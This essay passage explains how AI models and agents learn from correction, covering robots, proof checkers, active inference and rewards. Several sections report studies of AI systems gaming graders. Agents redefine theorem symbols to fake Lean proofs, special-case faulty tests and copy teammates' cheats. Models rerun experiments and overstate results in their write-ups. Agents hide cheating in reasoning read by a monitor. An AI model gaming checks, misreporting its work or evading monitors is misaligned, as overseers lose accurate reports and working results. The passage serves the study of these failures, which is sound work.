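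An agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools, can receive both kinds of correction. While working on a program, it may run the tests, see that one has failed and rewrite a function. The test result changes its context but not its weights. During training, the final score then changes the weights. After release, the agent can still see failed tests, but they normally don't change its weights.

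Acting can also help a system identify its own effects. Suppose someone could see the world only through dozens of security cameras and had to work out which person on the screens was her. She could look for her hair colour, but waving a hand would be quicker. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to explain why they expect models to become more self-aware as they observe more of the consequences of their actions.

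### Robots that learn from success

Robots can get feedback from physical events. Coelho Mollo and Millière see Physical Intelligence's π-series models and Gemini Robotics as a change from earlier systems, because the training connects perception and action with success.

How close that connection is depends on where the training data came from. If people steered the robot and the network learned to copy them, the weights changed in response to recordings, as they would in the S-model. The weights can instead change in response to the results of the robot's own actions, as when it tries to lift a cup, a sensor registers whether the cup left the table, and the algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. Once training is over, the weights stay the same, but a slipping cup can still change the robot's next movement because the cup appears in the next camera image.

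Training on the robot's own successes helps answer the objection that a model borrows its purposes from raters, who can reward only what they believe. Whether a cup leaves the table doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If an internal state persists because it helped the robot lift cups, the case that it represents cups is stronger.

Such feedback is hard to get outside a laboratory. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, points out that robot systems such as RT-2 and RoboCat succeeded in controlled settings, with clear rewards that suited the task. Engineers also add safeguards outside the reward, such as collision avoidance. Systems like these need special sensors, someone to reset the scene after each attempt, or expensive simulators, whose feedback is only as accurate as their simulated physics. Ordinary kitchens don't have this equipment, and no sensor can directly measure whether food is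 tasty.

### The era of experience and its rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They predict that this will give agents superhuman abilities. Each agent would have a continuous stream of experience instead of separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep for months and keep improving its advice. Its rewards would come from signals in the world rather than from people's judgements of its answers.

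A sleep record is better evidence that advice works than a rater's opinion that it sounds sensible. But somebody still has to decide that the record is what matters. If the assistant is rewarded for the hours of sleep a watch records, and the watch counts lying still as sleep, the assistant can get more reward by persuading its user to stay in bed.

Wen makes a more general objection from the standpoint of active inference. People would no longer have to select the training data, but they would have to design a reward for each new goal. In Wen's example, a robot is told to complete an enzyme test efficiently, and during the test an indicator turns yellow, a sign of unexpected acid. If the robot is rewarded for speed, it might quickly add concentrated base, which could splash or damage the enzymes. Engineers could add penalties for both, but they would have to foresee every such hazard.

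Wen's alternative is an agent that minimises expected free energy. In simplified form, the score of a plan is:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of ln P(o | C))

Here o is what the agent will observe, and C is its preferences, expressed as a probability for each possible observation. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest score. Suppose C gives a splash a probability of 0.001 and no splash 0.999. If adding the base quickly has a one in ten chance of causing a splash and teaches the agent nothing, the score is about 0.69. If measuring the acidity first has no risk of a splash and would show which of two equally likely explanations is correct, the score is about −0.69, so the agent measures first.

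The agent has a reason to investigate without a separate reward for doing so, which is an advantage. But someone still had to choose the 0.001, which makes a splash worse than no splash by ln(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, just as a penalty of 6.9 would in a reward function. If the designer had chosen 0.5, the agent would have had no preference between a splash and no splash. Wen hopes that agents will learn to adapt their own preferences, as children generalise from what adults teach them. Silver and Sutton also want rewards to adapt, with guidance from users. The disagreement is therefore about how much of this adaptation can happen without people, and calling a reward a preference doesn't settle it.

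### Correction by a proof checker

Success is much easier to define in formal mathematics. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date their new era from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that earned a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof learned by constantly interacting with a formal proving system.

Such a system includes a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It calls the numbers 2m and 2n and writes that their sum is 2mn. The checker rejects this step, so the model changes it to 2(m + n), and the checker accepts the proof. Here the checker's verdicts change only the model's context, but in training they can also change its weights.

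This kind of feedback can support original work. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, August 2026) described new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, with proofs that others could check independently. That year, Google DeepMind gave a group of 100 agents a set of problems in Lean, a widely used proof checker. In the researchers' first documented run, the agents genuinely solved 37 of them, according to the technology site tbreak.

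These successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that reliable correction must come from the physical world. Lean doesn't need to observe the physical world to check a proof. If "the world" means the physical world, a model that works only with Lean gets no feedback from the world, yet Lean corrects it more reliably than most sensors correct a robot. Mathematical facts could also count as part of the world, but then contact with the world doesn't require senses, a body or anything physical to observe. Either way, the model benefits from a standard that its own confidence can't change.

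Lean can't check whether a theorem's assumptions hold in nature. A proof can show that planets move in ellipses if gravity weakens with the square of distance, but astronomers have to measure whether it does. Wen calls success in games and proofs "simulated agency" because fixed rules define success perfectly there, while most real tasks have no such rules.

A checker also cannot tell whether a formal statement captures what people meant by it. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook may mean something different there. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of the DeepMind agents found a way to exploit this sort of gap by changing the meaning of a theorem's symbols without changing the text, which made the statement trivial to prove. The software automatically added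 accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group then "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but they could not stop it.

### Work that is harder to check

Much valuable work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents produced.

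Other evaluations point the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tried models on the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard for Epoch's employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

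This is what we would expect if models improve fastest where they get frequent and reliable correction. But it isn't a clean test, because open-ended tasks often also require more background knowledge, and experts may disagree about what a good result is.

Scientific experiments provide feedback even when nobody knows the answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model could run as many experiments as fit within 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access. Epoch compared their gains with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen.

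On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. This fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only gains from legitimate improvements. Fable 5's method didn't help. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training still couldn't match it, so thinking of the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of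 the model it was training. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, the models had good evidence that their methods weren't working, but their reports didn't change to fit it, so the last of the four conditions for tool feedback wasn't met. The experiments also changed only the weights of the models that the agents were training, not the agents' own.

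### Learning what the grader accepts

Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, which *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit because the algorithm receives only the score, not the quality the score is supposed to measure.

Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass half the time. If developers train the model to imitate every attempt that passed, the odds of cheating double in each round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, when the model cheats in about 56 per cent of its attempts. If honest attempts passed 95 per cent of the time, cheating would take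 about 90 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Training therefore favours cheating most on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly.

This model is in a closed loop with its grader throughout. More rounds of feedback don't improve its programs, because cheats and real solutions both pass the tests. Stricter tests would help, but adding a monitor to the grading can recreate the problem. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read agents' reasoning for signs of cheating, and its verdict became part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

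A habit learned this way is stored in the weights, so it can affect other behaviour too. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that learned to exploit their training tasks also became more deceptive and more willing to take harmful actions in tests. The released models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 did none of this in the same tests, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably cause it.

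### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread while every model's weights stay fixed. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed them not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. The agents ran on six models, with about 80 per cent on gpt-5.6-luna.

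Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid attributed the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that any program that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

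The effect of a teammate's example was even larger. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them afterwards cheated.

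Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission and that the cheat supplies a method. The second explanation would account for agents copying rejected cheats, since a rejected cheat still shows them how to pass the faulty test. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the feedback alone doesn't determine how a model will respond.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

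Warnings from honest agents worked best if they came early. In one experiment with unlabelled submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat and no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But they show how accurate feedback can mislead agents. The "accepted" label accurately indicated what the automatic check would allow, and most agents adjusted to it, but the check didn't correctly identify which programs worked.

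### Changing the reading instead of the room

The visitor who expected 20 degrees and read 24 could reduce her prediction error by opening a window or by holding a cold spoon against the thermometer. Both would lower the reading, but the spoon would leave the room as warm as before. Similarly, an agent that writes code that handles only the test inputs makes the tests pass without making the program work.

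Kulveit and colleagues expected closed loops to encourage this general kind of action. They predicted that if the results of a model's actions fed back into its training, the model would learn to change the world to match its predictions, even if nobody tried to make it more like an agent. Agents that cheat on tests are only partial evidence for this, because developers deliberately trained them to complete tasks, using rewards as well as prediction errors, and no weights changed in Vaid's experiments.

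Forecasting would be a more direct test. Suppose a widely used model predicts that shops will run out of flour. Its users stock up, the shops run out, and reports of the shortage enter the model's next round of training. The forecast has come true, so the prediction error is low, but the model may have learned to cause shortages rather than foresee them. Researchers could check by publishing a random selection of its forecasts and keeping the rest secret. If only the published forecasts tended to come true, the model would be influencing events without being able to foresee them.

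A system can change the world without any problem, as a robot does when it fetches a cup. The problem arises when the system can change the signal without changing what the signal is supposed to measure. A truthful report about the room also has to account for the system's own actions. After using the spoon, the visitor can truthfully report what the thermometer reads, but she can't use the reading as evidence that the room has cooled.

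### Learning after release

In Vaid's experiments, the effect of seeing an accepted cheat mostly disappeared when a new agent took over, because fixed weights keep any lesson, good or bad, from lasting. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

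Researchers are working on models that would keep what they learn. In Hernández-Lobato's proposal, a small network turns a user's material into adjustments to a larger network's weights. The system tracks the uncertainty of these adjustments and revises them as the session continues. The proposal includes a protocol for comparing this approach with retrieval and with leaving the material in the prompt.

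*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Jiajun Fan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that edits itself. Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on the paper, writes that in one test the model had to repair a damaged version of itself, and that larger models did better. SnipVote's 2026 summary reports that accuracy on problems the model hadn't seen rose 6.6 points after a few hours on a single processor, and that smaller models broke themselves. This is evidence that a model can make useful lasting changes to itself after training. But a model could get better at algebra this way without learning new facts, such as that a bridge has closed.

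A model that learned from its users would also need a way to filter out wrong corrections. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true. Users correct 80 per cent of its mistakes but also wrongly dispute 2 per cent of its true claims. If the model accepted every correction, it would fix 40 errors and introduce 19, so its errors would fall from 50 to 29. If 990 of the claims were true, it would fix 8 errors and introduce about 20, so its errors would rise from 10 to about 22. A more accurate model therefore has to check corrections more carefully before making them permanent.

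Lasting memory could also make cheating permanent. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment if it entered a shared memory or a training set. For now, the weights of conventional models stay fixed after release.
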